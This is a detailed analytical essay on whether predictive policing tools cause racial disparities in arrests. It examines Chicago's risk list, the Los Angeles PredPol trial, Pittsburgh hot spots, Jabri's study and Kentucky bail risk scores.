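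Police action also affects the model's output in several ways, so less biased predictions require changing policing first. Hung and Yen conclude that police action is the main cause of discrimination where police use predictive software, and that revising the algorithm can reduce that discrimination only to a limited extent.

To support this, Hung and Yen compare Chicago with Kanagawa, Japan, where police also used a predictive system but nobody reported racial discrimination. They attribute the difference to the history of race-related abuse by American police. They also point out that discrimination in Chicago persisted after the police replaced the list with the new risk model, and they cite the Los Angeles field trial, which found no significant increase in biased arrests.

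Hung and Yen look beyond the police and see the risk of violence as a product of housing discrimination and neighbourhood neglect. After the Second World War, federal programmes guaranteed home loans for millions of families but largely excluded Black ones, who were left in neighbourhoods that governments and banks neglected. Hung and Yen cite a study of murders in Chicago from 1965 to 2020, which found that Black residents of majority-Black neighbourhoods faced very different murder rates from Black residents elsewhere. They would keep predictive tools, but with stronger checks on police power and as part of a wider social safety net.

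### Broadbent's account of causation

The comparison with Kanagawa relies on the philosopher Alex Broadbent's account of causation. He argues that people who ask for a cause usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The answer must be a difference between the case where the effect occurred and a case where it did not.

Hung and Yen give the example of a logician who arrives late for a lecture. She would not have arrived at all without oxygen, so oxygen made a difference to what happened. But oxygen is also present when she arrives on time, so it does not explain why she was late rather than on time. Her delayed flight does explain this, because her flight is not delayed on the days she arrives on time.

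Broadbent starts with the effect and looks for what distinguishes cases where it occurs from cases where it doesn't. The interventionist test starts with a change in a possible cause and examines its effect. Broadbent's method is good at picking a relevant cause out of many background conditions, but it does not measure how much the effect would change if someone removed that cause.

The answer also depends on what Chicago is compared with. If we ask why Chicago had a racial disparity and Kanagawa apparently did not, the history of American policing is an obvious candidate. But suppose the disparity in Chicago grew from one year to the next, and the only relevant change was the introduction of the list. If we ask why it grew, Broadbent's method would pick out the list. Both answers could be true. Hung and Yen's comparison with Japan addresses the first kind of question, but the dispute about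 what a tool adds concerns the second.

### Does the argument show that the tool adds little?

Hung and Yen's graph includes an arrow from the model's output to police action, which completes a second cycle, the feedback loop that critics fear. Removing the model would break this cycle but leave the first one, so the disparity might shrink but would not vanish. The graph cannot show how much it might shrink, because the arrows don't indicate the size of each effect.

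Suppose outside causes add 5 stops per 100 residents to a racial gap each year, and the old cycle carries half of each year's gap into the next. The gap settles at 10, since 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If a model carries over another 2% of the gap, the gap settles at 5/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or about 10.4, and the model accounts for 4% of it. If the model instead carries over another 25%, the graph is the same, but the gap settles at 5/(1 − 0.5 − 0.25) = 20, and the model accounts for 50% of it.

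Calling police action the main cause also hides part of the model's effect, because the model can affect residents only through what the police do. When an officer stops a man because he is on the list, the stop appears in the graph as police action. Police action would therefore be at the centre of this graph even if officers only followed the software.

Kanagawa is a weak comparison because its residents, crime, laws and police all differ from Chicago's. The contrast therefore cannot isolate a history of racial abuse as the reason for the different result. Hung and Yen themselves note that most factors affecting public cooperation with the police in Japan have little to do with race. A lack of reported discrimination is also weaker evidence than a measurement showing no disparity. At most, Kanagawa suggests that predictive software does not always produce racial discrimination, which few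 critics would dispute.

We can learn even less about the tool's share of the disparity from the 2019 update. It replaced one model with another, and both scored people because of their arrests. If both added the same amount to the disparity, the disparity would persist after the update, however large that amount was. The new model also lasted less than ten months. Hollywood said in a 2024 presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that the police never decided what to do with the model's predictions.

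Hung and Yen concede that a model can still indirectly cause biased arrests through police action, and that the update may have achieved little because of how the police used it.

### A better case for their conclusion

The history of the list supports Hung and Yen better than their graph does. A feedback loop can run through the model only if new arrests change the scores. But the first list stayed the same throughout RAND's evaluation, and the police did not update the later scores between August 2016 and January 2019. During those periods, officers could keep using the list to go after the same people, but the resulting arrests could not raise anyone's score. A loop remained possible in the years between, when new versions of the list used new arrest data.

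The list also seems to have had only a weak effect on police action, at least in the pilot. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the meetings where district commanders answer for crime in their areas, and 69% did not mention the list. Most commanders told officers only to visit the people on it or to make contact if they noticed them. A few presentations prompted senior officers to give guidance, which included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. This guidance and the extra street contacts suggest that the list had some effect on what police did.

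When the police retired the model in November 2019, they kept the custom notifications. The Inspector General noted that people referred by other means could still face the harsher charges. In that programme, at least, the punishment outlasted the prediction, much as one would expect from Hung and Yen's argument. It is unclear whether the same people kept receiving the visits. A simple comparison of racial gaps before and after the shutdown could not separate the effect of retiring the model from that of the pandemic, which reached Chicago about four months later.

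A list drawn up by officers might also have been no fairer. In Philadelphia, the criminologists Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi asked officers and police analysts to name the most dangerous people in their districts, and an algorithm was significantly more accurate, according to the National Academies record. But to find how much of a racial disparity the tool causes, researchers would have to compare the racial make-up of its list with that of the officers' list, and what police did to the people on each.

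Hung and Yen's argument is strongest as a claim about where reformers should act. Both cycles in their graph pass through police action, so less biased policing would weaken both, while removing the model would break only one. That is a good reason to reform the police first, but it doesn't show that the model's own contribution is small.

### Unfair even if the effect is small

Some critics of predictive policing would object even if the tools caused almost none of the racial disparity. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that relying on evidence that reflects an earlier injustice is morally troubling because it compounds the original wrong. Chicago's scores are an example. A man who grew up in a segregated, neglected neighbourhood was more likely to be shot. Being shot could raise his score, a high score could bring a police visit, and the visit could lead to harsher charges later. He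 would have a complaint even if the list had not changed the citywide racial gap.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's principle is too broad. They imagine a system that uses cameras spread evenly across a city to send police to violent crimes as they happen. If past injustice has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, the system will send more officers there, and innocent residents will face more mistaken stops. This also compounds injustice, but responding to a crime seen on camera seems less unfair than sending patrols because of an area's past crime figures.

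They propose testing instead whether the evidence would still be informative without the structural injustice. To do this, one identifies the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and asks whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, one imagines a society otherwise much like ours but without the mechanism, and asks whether the evidence would still predict the outcome.

Camera footage passes the test because a camera would record a crime in any society. Past crime figures fail where they predict future crime only because of segregation, disinvestment and concentrated poverty, but they can pass in other cases. For example, a station attracts pickpockets because it is crowded, and a burst of burglaries on one block may predict another for reasons unrelated to injustice.

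Loi and colleagues argue that the test requires only reasonable confidence about particular mechanisms, so it can be used even if nobody knows what a just society would look like. For example, we can be fairly sure that witnesses would still see and report crimes in a society that had never had segregated housing.

Age, which accounted for most of the variation in the fifth version of Chicago's scores, would probably pass Loi and colleagues' test, because people tend to grow out of violent crime. Drug arrests would probably fail, because they depend heavily on where officers patrol. Having been shot is harder to classify. In Loi and colleagues' medical example, injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities, and diabetes makes a drug less effective. Diabetes passes their test because the drug would work less well for diabetics in a just society too. Being shot may likewise predict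 further violence in any society, even if injustice largely determines who gets shot.

Each piece of evidence either passes or fails the test, but a risk score combines many pieces, and Loi and colleagues do not say how much tainted evidence a score can contain before it fails. A score that passes can still be unfair in other ways. For example, a young man's age may be legitimate evidence, but in Chicago he had a score only because the police had arrested him.

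Loi and colleagues say that failing the test calls for more caution about punitive uses of the evidence, such as extra patrols, and strengthens the case for supportive ones, such as street lighting or community mediation. Researchers have also used Chicago's police records for supportive purposes. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on the records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot. The UChicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021) describes a risk assessment that helps organisations find men at high risk of gun violence and offer them services. The research team does not share the confidential data behind the predictions with the police or anyone else.

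Custom notifications were police visits that offered people help but also exposed them to harsher charges. Police attempted 1,024 of these visits in 2016 and completed 558, according to press figures that Hung and Yen cite. Only 26 people went on to attend a meeting.

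## The Los Angeles trial: computer predictions against human analysts

The Los Angeles police allowed a randomized trial of patrols, whereas Chicago's police refused to let researchers choose the people on their list at random. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions followed a map from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. Brantingham and colleagues later used the arrest records to see whether the algorithm had changed the racial make-up of the people arrested.

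### Two maps a day

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Every day the analyst and the algorithm separately predicted where burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars would occur, each marking twenty boxes per shift on a map. A random number generator then picked one of the two maps for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical except for the position of the boxes, and neither officers nor their commanders knew which one they had. Officers had instructions to "get in the box" when they had time between calls, and to police what they saw there.

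The researchers discarded days when the analyst was absent, which left 510.

| Division | Period | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | November 2011 – April 2012 | 62 | 62 |
| North Hollywood | March – September 2012 | 82 | 70 |
| Southwest | May 2012 – January 2013 | 117 | 117 |
| Total | | 261 | 249 |

The same officers worked the same streets on both kinds of day, so a lasting difference in arrests should come from the maps.

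The analysts spent up to two hours a day studying recent reports and maps of the past week's crimes, and tended to put boxes where crimes had just happened. The algorithm used a year of records and chose the same boxes much more often. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The algorithm was also more accurate, with its boxes containing 4.2% of the targeted crimes across the three divisions, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes.

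### Arrests across the divisions

The table shows arrests anywhere in each division, inside or outside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues scaled up North Hollywood's algorithm figures from 70 days to 82 to match its number of analyst days.

| Division and map | Black | Latino | White | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst | 117 | 700 | 199 | 11.5% |
| Foothill, algorithm | 118 | 756 | 218 | 10.8% |
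| North Hollywood, analyst | 241 | 927 | 446 | 14.9% |
| North Hollywood, algorithm | 228 | 880 | 423 | 14.9% |
| Southwest, analyst | 1,887 | 843 | 110 | 66.4% |
| Southwest, algorithm | 1,818 | 811 | 73 | 67.3% |

Brantingham and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to check whether race was related to which map was used. The test compares the two kinds of day within each division and then combines the results, so that differences between the divisions, such as Southwest's much larger Black share, do not distort the comparison.

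Arrests of white people show how the test works. Southwest's officers made 183 during the trial. If the choice of map made no difference, about 94 should have fallen on analyst days, matching those days' share of all arrests. The actual number was 110, which is 16 more than expected. Foothill had two fewer than expected and North Hollywood had almost exactly the expected number, so the total was 14 above expectation. Chance alone would typically move the total about 17 in either direction.

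The test of all three racial groups together gives a p-value of 0.70, meaning that if the maps made no difference, chance would produce a racial imbalance at least this large 70% of the time.

Southwest's results differ from that combined figure. White arrests there fell by a third on algorithm days, while Black arrests fell by only 4%. A chi-squared test on Southwest's figures alone gives a p-value of about 0.05. With three divisions, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in seven. This is weak evidence of a racial effect, but Southwest is the division where critics would most expect one.

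### Arrests inside the boxes

Only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a change there could be hidden in the division totals. Officers made 326 arrests in the algorithm's boxes, almost twice the 169 in the analysts'. Black people accounted for 100 of the 157 extra arrests. In the Southwest division, officers arrested 71 Black people in the analysts' boxes and 158 in the algorithm's, and six white people in each.

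The racial make-up of arrests did not differ detectably between the algorithm's boxes and the analysts' boxes (p = 0.40), but the number of arrests was small. Within divisions, the Black share of arrests was on average 5.6 percentage points higher in the algorithm's boxes, with a 95% range from about 2 points lower to 13 points higher. An effect of 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

The extra arrests in the boxes probably replaced arrests elsewhere. If they had added to the usual number, total arrests should have risen by about 157. The total fell by 145, and chance does not easily explain so large a gap. The algorithm seems to have changed where officers made arrests more than how many they made, which is still a real change for people living near the boxes.

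Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. They divided arrests by reported crimes and compared the rates for the algorithm's and the analyst's maps, in that order. The rates were similar in North Hollywood (5.6% and 7.0%) and Southwest (10.7% and 10.3%), and the algorithm's was lower in Foothill (8.5% and 14.9%). Time on patrol explains little of the doubling, because officers spent only about 12% longer in the algorithm's boxes.

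The crime totals behind those rates, however, add up to about 3,700 crimes in the algorithm's boxes, while Mohler and colleagues counted only 81 burglaries and car crimes there, even though those types made up more than half of all reported crime. The larger totals cannot be a simple count of crimes in the boxes during the trial, and the paper does not explain them. The smaller counts lead to much the same conclusion, since there were about 3.9 arrests per targeted crime in the algorithm's boxes and 3.8 in the analysts'.

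Arrests per crime also measure only part of how unequally the algorithm may have affected people. If the algorithm sends officers to busier streets where more of the people are Black, Black residents may face more arrests even though the rate per crime stays the same.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

An effect is still possible with a p-value of 0.70, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of how large it could have been. Within divisions, the Black share of all arrests averaged 0.3 percentage points higher on algorithm days, with a 95% range from 1.3 points lower to 1.8 points higher. At the top of that range, the algorithm would have caused about 100 of the roughly 5,300 arrests on algorithm days to be of Black people rather than others.

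The comparison between Black and white arrests is less precise because officers arrested far fewer white people. The ratio of Black to white arrests was about 9% higher with the algorithm, with a range from 7% lower to 27% higher. Neither group's population depended on the map, so the ratio of their arrest rates changed by the same percentage. The formula for the tool's share then gives about 8%, with a range from −8% to 22%.

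These results fit the deflationary claim and count against the idea that switching from analysts to PredPol greatly widened the racial gap in arrests. But they don't rule out a share of a fifth, which few people would consider small. The true uncertainty is also somewhat larger, because these calculations treat every arrest as independent, even though officers sometimes arrest several people at once and the lottery assigned whole days rather than individual arrests.

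### Analysts as the comparison condition

Human analysts are a sensible comparison for a police force deciding whether to buy software, since most large American forces already use crime maps. But the analysts, like the software, used the department's records to choose which places to target. If both kinds of map sent too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, the trial would show no difference between them. The trial therefore cannot show how targeted patrols affect racial disparities compared with ordinary patrols. Mohler and colleagues considered a comparison without policing impractical and unethical, but an experiment could still compare targeted patrols with ordinary ones.

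The analysts' days were also more like PredPol's days than like normal police work. On both, officers carried a map of twenty boxes where they knew someone expected crime. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this knowledge could make officers more suspicious of minority residents inside a box. If it did so equally on both kinds of day, the comparison would not detect it. Officers also weren't told whether a computer or an analyst had made the map. This removed any effect of knowing the source, which could matter because officers may trust a computer's prediction more, or less, than an analyst's.

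The trial also does not isolate the difference between a computer and a person. The analysts did about as well as a simple map of the past seven days' crimes, so some of PredPol's advantage may have come from using a year of data. Researchers in Pittsburgh later tested ten forecasting methods on violent crime. For the small areas that police can realistically patrol, a simple 12-month average was the most accurate, and a model from the same family as PredPol's was the least accurate. An analyst with a spreadsheet and more months of crime data might have chosen boxes much more like the algorithm's.

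### Slow effects and unrecorded stops

Switching maps every day let the trial measure immediate effects, but made a feedback loop hard to detect because both maps drew on the same crime records. If officers following the algorithm on Monday recorded an extra car theft, that report could influence both the algorithm's and the analyst's maps on Tuesday. Over time, patrols on both kinds of day could drift towards the same neighbourhoods, and the trial would detect no difference between them. Each division also took part for only about six to eight months, while the algorithm used a year of records. Researchers would need to test each method in separate areas, with separate records, for much longer to detect a loop.

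The trial did not measure stops or searches either. Brantingham and colleagues think these are unlikely to have risen without arrests rising too, because officers would have had to make fewer arrests per stop. But most police contacts do not end in arrest, and the researchers themselves cite a figure of only 1.6% for the Los Angeles police. Even if the true rate were several times higher, 1,000 extra stops would add only tens of arrests to a total of more than 5,000. Officers could therefore have stopped many more Black residents without a noticeable change in the arrest figures.

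Patrols may also have been much lighter in later, routine use. During the trial, officers logged an average of 20 minutes per visit to a box. In January 2019, about 74% of visits lasted less than a minute, according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because officers logged their own visits in the trial and vehicle trackers recorded the later ones. Still, officers who only drive past a box have little chance to change who gets arrested. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) reports that the department dropped PredPol in 2020 and that its chief cited the cost.

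### The researchers' ties to PredPol

Most of the people who tested PredPol had ties to the company. The published version of the arrest study lists Brantingham and George Mohler as co-founders and directors, but lists no such tie for the third author, Matthew Valasik. The original trial paper had seven authors. Mohler and Brantingham were co-founders, and three others sat on PredPol's board of advisors. Of the remaining two, one worked for the Los Angeles police and the other for Kent Police in England, where the researchers also tested the algorithm's accuracy.

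These ties are a good reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the result. The lottery limited the researchers' influence over which days the algorithm got, and anyone can repeat the racial comparison using the published counts. The researchers had more freedom in choosing what to measure and how to interpret it. They concluded that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" under the trial's conditions. Their evidence does not support a claim that strong because, as they acknowledge in the same paper, they cannot tell whether the arrests on both kinds of day were biased to begin with.

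### Predicted hot spots in Pittsburgh

A later experiment in Pittsburgh did compare targeted patrols with ordinary policing. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* reports that researchers divided each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar area and past violence. They randomly chose which half of each zone would get the targeted patrols first, then switched the patrols to the other half every week from November 2017 to November 2018.

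In the active halves, police received a weekly list of 36 hot spots, each 500 feet square. Half were chronic hot spots with a long record of violence, identified by the 12-month average. The other half were temporary hot spots, where a neural network forecast that violence would rise above its usual level. The model also identified hot spots in the inactive halves, but the researchers did not share these with the police. Each active hot spot received an average of 12.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for inactive ones. Department policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement.

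The active hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes, 25% fewer than the 95 in the inactive ones. They also had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a 40% reduction. If police patrols protect people in this way, an assessment of their racial effects should count victims as well as arrests.

The count of four arrests mentioned earlier includes any made in the half hour after a patrol, and the researchers counted more than 24,000 patrols, not 20,000. Two arrests were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The paper concludes that there was no evidence of excessive arrests of minorities, but it doesn't give the race of the four people or the number of arrests in the inactive hot spots, so it doesn't allow a racial comparison like the one in Los Angeles.

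Even if all four people arrested on these patrols were Black, their arrests could hardly have changed the city's racial disparity. This conclusion does not cover stops, searches or later arrests based on what officers learned on patrol. The experiment tested only where officers went, and every hot spot patrol in Pittsburgh was supposed to follow the same community-focused policy, so the conclusion also may not apply to forces that patrol more aggressively.

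As in Los Angeles, the people who designed the Pittsburgh system also evaluated it. The project ended in December 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, an independent group that urged the city to keep the programme suspended, knew of no outside review. Several of its members thought the system was probably better than the human decisions it supplemented, but all agreed that the system's lack of transparency and public accountability justified the suspension.

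Measuring the racial effect of sending officers to a predicted box requires a comparison with places the police did not target, as in Pittsburgh, and data on the race of people arrested, as in Los Angeles. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) had both because of a change in the crimes PredPol used for its predictions.

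## A change in PredPol's inputs: what happens inside the predicted boxes

Jabri, an economist at the University of Sydney, studied an American jurisdiction on condition of not naming it. It has more than a million residents, of whom 15–20% are Black, 40–45% white and 25–30% Hispanic. On 20 November 2019, its police changed the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes for the day shift. The software kept calculating which boxes it would have chosen under the old settings, but no longer showed them to officers. These unseen boxes are the comparison group, because they had similar forecasts but nobody was directing officers to them.

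### How a box gets on the map

In the formula that Mohler and colleagues published, a box's forecast is its background rate plus an increase after each crime that gradually fades. Suppose a box has a background rate (μ) of 0.01 crimes a day, and each crime leads to an average of 0.2 further crimes there (θ) after an average delay of five days, so the increase fades at a rate (ω) of 1/5 per day. A car theft today raises the forecast by θω, or 0.04, to 0.05 crimes a day. The increase shrinks to about 0.015 after five days and to less than 0.001 after twenty. Its total over time is θ, the 0.2 expected further crimes. The box would rank above a neighbouring box with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime for about three and a half days after the theft, and below it after that.

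The program estimates μ, θ and ω from crime records by alternating between two steps, as Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024) explain in *Predictive Policing*. Starting from provisional values, it calculates the probability that each recorded crime followed from an earlier one in the same box. It then updates θ to the share of crimes that were follow-ons, 1/ω to their average delay, and each box's μ to its remaining crimes per day.

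In Jabri's jurisdiction, officers received the 24 boxes with the highest forecasts in each district for each shift. A box got on the map if its forecast was higher than almost every other box's in its district, whatever its absolute level of risk. A quiet district therefore got as many boxes as a violent one, and a box could drop off the map because forecasts rose elsewhere in the district. Turnover was high, and nearly half of the 1,924 boxes that made the original list during the study did so on fewer than six day shifts.

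### Boxes that officers stopped receiving

Before the change, the forecasts used aggravated assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, break-ins to cars and calls about gunfire. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which moved boxes with many recent burglaries up the ranking and pushed others off the map. The official in charge of PredPol told Jabri that the change came about randomly. Officers' maps carried the same "All Crimes" label before and after, so they had little reason to patrol differently. The change therefore comes close to the intervention that the causal test requires.

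Jabri used data from 20 May 2019 to 1 March 2020. Boxes on the original list have more crime than the rest of their district because the software selects them for it. Jabri tested whether that difference was smaller while officers were receiving the list, adjusting for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, conditions in the district on that shift, and whether the box was on the new list. The last adjustment is necessary because some boxes were on both lists, so officers were still told to visit them.

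The boxes that officers stopped receiving were not a random sample of the old list. They probably had fewer recent burglaries, so they may have been safer to begin with. If the adjustments missed part of that difference, the study would tend to understate how much crime the patrols prevented.

A seasonal effect is harder to rule out. Officers received the original list from late spring to autumn, but not in winter. The analysis removes seasonal changes that affect a whole district, but not those confined to its riskiest blocks, such as a street of bars that empties in January. Repeating the calculation for the same months a year earlier would help check for such local changes, but Jabri does not report doing so.

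The police did not track their cars, so the study measures the effect of sending officers a box, whether or not they went there. Officers were told to visit boxes between calls and patrol as usual. Jabri infers that they went, because calls about gunfire rose by 0.58 per 1,000 boxes (95% range 0.07 to 1.09). Residents may report gunfire more readily when police are nearby, and officers may hear more of it themselves.

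These rates count a box once for every shift it was on the list. Jabri does not give the total number of boxes, but the published rates work out to whole numbers of crimes and arrests if the original list contained about 41,000 boxes over the whole study, including 26,500 before the change. If so, the evidence that officers followed the map comes from about 20 calls.

### Less crime in the boxes

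Serious crime (aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft) was lower by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes when officers received the list. That is 31% of the average for those boxes, but the 95% range runs from almost zero to 5.8. Crime did not seem to move to the eight surrounding boxes. If it had, the fall would have been smaller with those boxes included, but it was larger, at 4.8 per 1,000 (range 0.4 to 9.2). Some displacement is still possible because the ranges are so wide.

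Jabri also tried a regression discontinuity, comparing boxes just above the 24-box cut-off with boxes just below it. Jabri had only the lists, not the forecasts behind them, and so trained a neural network to reconstruct the forecasts from crime records. The network correctly classified 92% of boxes, and the comparison showed a larger fall in serious crime, of 5.0 per 1,000. But the method drops misclassified boxes, and boxes near the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify, so it discards some of the boxes that matter most to the comparison. Jabri did not apply the method to arrests by race, so it provides no second check on the racial findings.

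The main estimate amounts to about 77 fewer serious crimes across the jurisdiction in the six months before the change. That is about 3% of daytime serious crime in all the places PredPol flagged at any point between March 2018 and March 2020.

### Arrests by race

Jabri also estimated how many people of each race police would have arrested for crimes in the same boxes if officers had not received the list. The table converts those rates into counts for the six months before the change.

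| Type of crime | Black, expected without the list | Black, actual | White, expected without the list | White, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime | 26.2 | 24 | 10.9 | 2 |
| Serious property crime | 33.5 | 10 | 14.6 | 0 |
| Both | 59.7 | 34 | 25.5 | 2 |

For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell by 82% and arrests of Black people by 8%. Jabri's test of racial disparity compares these two percentages and gives a p-value of 0.085. With the surrounding boxes included, white arrests fell by 68% and Black arrests rose by 24%, with a p-value of 0.019. Both falls in white arrests are statistically significant, but neither change in Black arrests is. The disparity therefore grew mainly because police arrested fewer white people.

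Jabri considers the results consistent with enforcement becoming more racially disproportionate inside the boxes. The arrests for violent crime have other possible explanations. Patrols may have deterred more white offenders, or officers may have been more lenient with white suspects, and arrest counts cannot distinguish between the two. The numbers are also very small. The 95% range for the fall in white arrests runs from almost none to about 18, which is more than the roughly 11 such arrests police would have made without the list.

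The finding also depends on measuring disparity in percentages. In numbers of arrests, the gap between Black and white people widened from about 15 to 22 for violent crime but narrowed from about 19 to 10 for property crime. For both types together, the gap hardly changed, from 34 to 32, even though the ratio of Black to white arrests rose from 2.3 to 17. The tool's share of the gap in arrest numbers is 30% for violent crime and −7% for both types together, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

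Traffic enforcement comes closer to what critics fear, because officers have wide discretion and usually have to be present to notice an offence. Reported traffic incidents rose by 0.78 per 1,000 boxes, or about 21 in six months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 1.6. Arrests of Black people in these incidents also rose, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. The racial difference has a p-value of 0.047, but the rise in arrests of Black people is significant only at the 10% level, so Jabri calls this evidence suggestive. The data also leave out any stop that did not produce an incident report.

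Jabri compared the effects on Black and white arrests four times: for violent crime in the boxes, for violent crime in the wider area, for property crime (p = 0.64) and for traffic. A standard correction for running four tests would leave none of the results statistically significant. The study is still a working paper, and its latest public draft, from March 2023, has the same estimates as the November 2021 draft.

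The findings on crime suggest that a feedback loop could lower or raise a box's next forecast. Fewer assaults and thefts lower it, while extra calls about gunfire raise it. PredPol did not use traffic incidents as an input in this jurisdiction, but if it had, patrols could have generated records that brought officers back to the same boxes.

### Where the boxes fall

The racial effect of a predicted box depends partly on who lives or spends time there. The best evidence on where PredPol placed its boxes comes from The Markup (2021), which analysed 5.9 million predictions covering 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. The predictions came from unsecured cloud storage, linked from the Los Angeles police website, that held PredPol's reports for dozens of forces.

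The analysis used census block groups, which generally have between 600 and 3,000 residents. In 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the Black share of the population was higher in the most-targeted 5% of block groups than in the jurisdiction as a whole. The Latino share was higher in 21 jurisdictions, and the white share in only eight. In Salisbury, Maryland, the typical block group was about 26% Black, while the most-targeted ones averaged at least 51% Black.

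The overall association was modest. The median rank correlation between predictions and Black population was 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. For households earning less than $45,000 a year, it was 0.27, so predictions followed low income at least as closely as race.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so comparisons based on them can err in either direction. In 36 of 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010, the most-targeted blocks had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered sports fields and shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas, where the people officers meet may live elsewhere.

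Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that some areas received more boxes because residents there reported more crime. That does not explain every prediction. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug offences, even though the company says police should not use its software to forecast such offences.

### From exposure to a citywide gap

Differences in exposure do not measure the tool's effect. In arrest records released by 11 police departments, The Markup found that arrests in predicted areas were as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. Officers may have ignored the boxes, as in Plainfield, or their visits may have made no difference to arrests. The Markup had too little patrol data to tell.

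Even if officers visit every box, a lopsided map can widen or narrow a racial gap. The table shows three possibilities for a hypothetical city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, where police previously arrested more Black people than white people.

| Residents of patrolled areas (Black / white) | Change in arrests per 1,000 of those residents (Black / white) | Change in arrests (Black / white) | Change in the gap |
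|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 / 10,000 | +1 / +1 | +20 / +10 | +10 |
| 20,000 / 10,000 | −1 / −1 | −20 / −10 | −10 |
| 15,000 / 15,000 | +2 / +1 | +30 / +15 | +15 |

When twice as many Black residents live in the patrolled areas, the racial gap in arrests widens if patrols lead to more arrests and narrows if they prevent crimes that would have led to arrests. Even when the map exposes both groups equally to patrols, the gap widens if officers arrest Black people more readily.

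Jabri's rates already combine the effects of location and patrol, because they count arrests in the places where the boxes actually fell. Multiplying them by the number of boxes gives about nine fewer arrests of white people and two fewer of Black people for serious violent crime in six months. With property crime included, the totals are about 24 fewer arrests of white people and 26 fewer of Black people.

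The Black population here is less than half the size of the white population, so a similar fall in the number of arrests is a larger fall per resident for Black people. On these estimates, the list slightly narrowed the citywide gap in arrests per resident for serious crime inside the boxes. Including the surrounding boxes could reverse that result. The estimate for violent crime alone then becomes about 12 more Black arrests and 17 fewer white ones, though some arrests may be counted more than once because the areas overlap.

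Either way, the changes amount to a few dozen arrests in half a year, among more than a million people. By comparison, officers in the three Los Angeles divisions made about 5,300 arrests of all kinds on the trial's 249 algorithm days. The small size of the changes supports the deflationary claim for serious crime, but only for day shifts. It provides little evidence about traffic enforcement. Jabri's evidence of additional Black arrests is strongest there, although it covers only stops that officers wrote up.

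### Why the Los Angeles result can also be true

The randomised trial in Los Angeles found no detectable racial difference between arrests on PredPol's days and on the analysts' days. Jabri's results do not contradict this, because officers in Los Angeles had a map of boxes to visit on every day of the trial. Suppose that sending officers to marked boxes raises the ratio of Black to white arrests by 10% compared with ordinary patrol, whether PredPol or an analyst chooses the boxes. A trial of one map against the other would find no difference, while a comparison with ordinary patrol would find the 10% increase.

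The main Los Angeles comparison also covers whole divisions, not just the boxes. On algorithm days, 6% of all arrests were in the boxes. If the share was the same for white arrests, and patrols prevented four fifths of those in the boxes, the division's total white arrests would fall by less than 5%, which the trial could easily have missed.

If a police force would go back to analysts' maps after cancelling the contract, the Los Angeles trial is the better guide, and cancelling may barely change the racial gap in arrests. If the force would stop directing patrols to small areas altogether, Jabri's study is more relevant. The force might then make fewer traffic arrests of Black drivers, but residents could suffer more assaults and burglaries.

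## Kentucky bail: separating the score from the recommendation

A box on a PredPol map was both a forecast and an instruction to go there, so none of the police studies could separate the effects of the two. Kentucky's courts make that separation possible because pretrial staff had been calculating risk scores for years before a 2011 law introduced recommendations to judges for defendants with lower scores. The law did not change how staff calculated the scores.

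### What changed in June 2011

Kentucky's judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who is a court employee, describes the defendant and the alleged offence to the judge, who decides within minutes. The judge can set money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out, or require no payment, which researchers call lenient bail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot afford bail cannot pay a bondsman to post it.

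At the time of the reform, officers used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions that gave a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge heard only the risk level. Another pending case added 7 points, far more than any other answer. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse would score 13, or moderate risk. One old felony conviction would raise the score to 14, or high risk.

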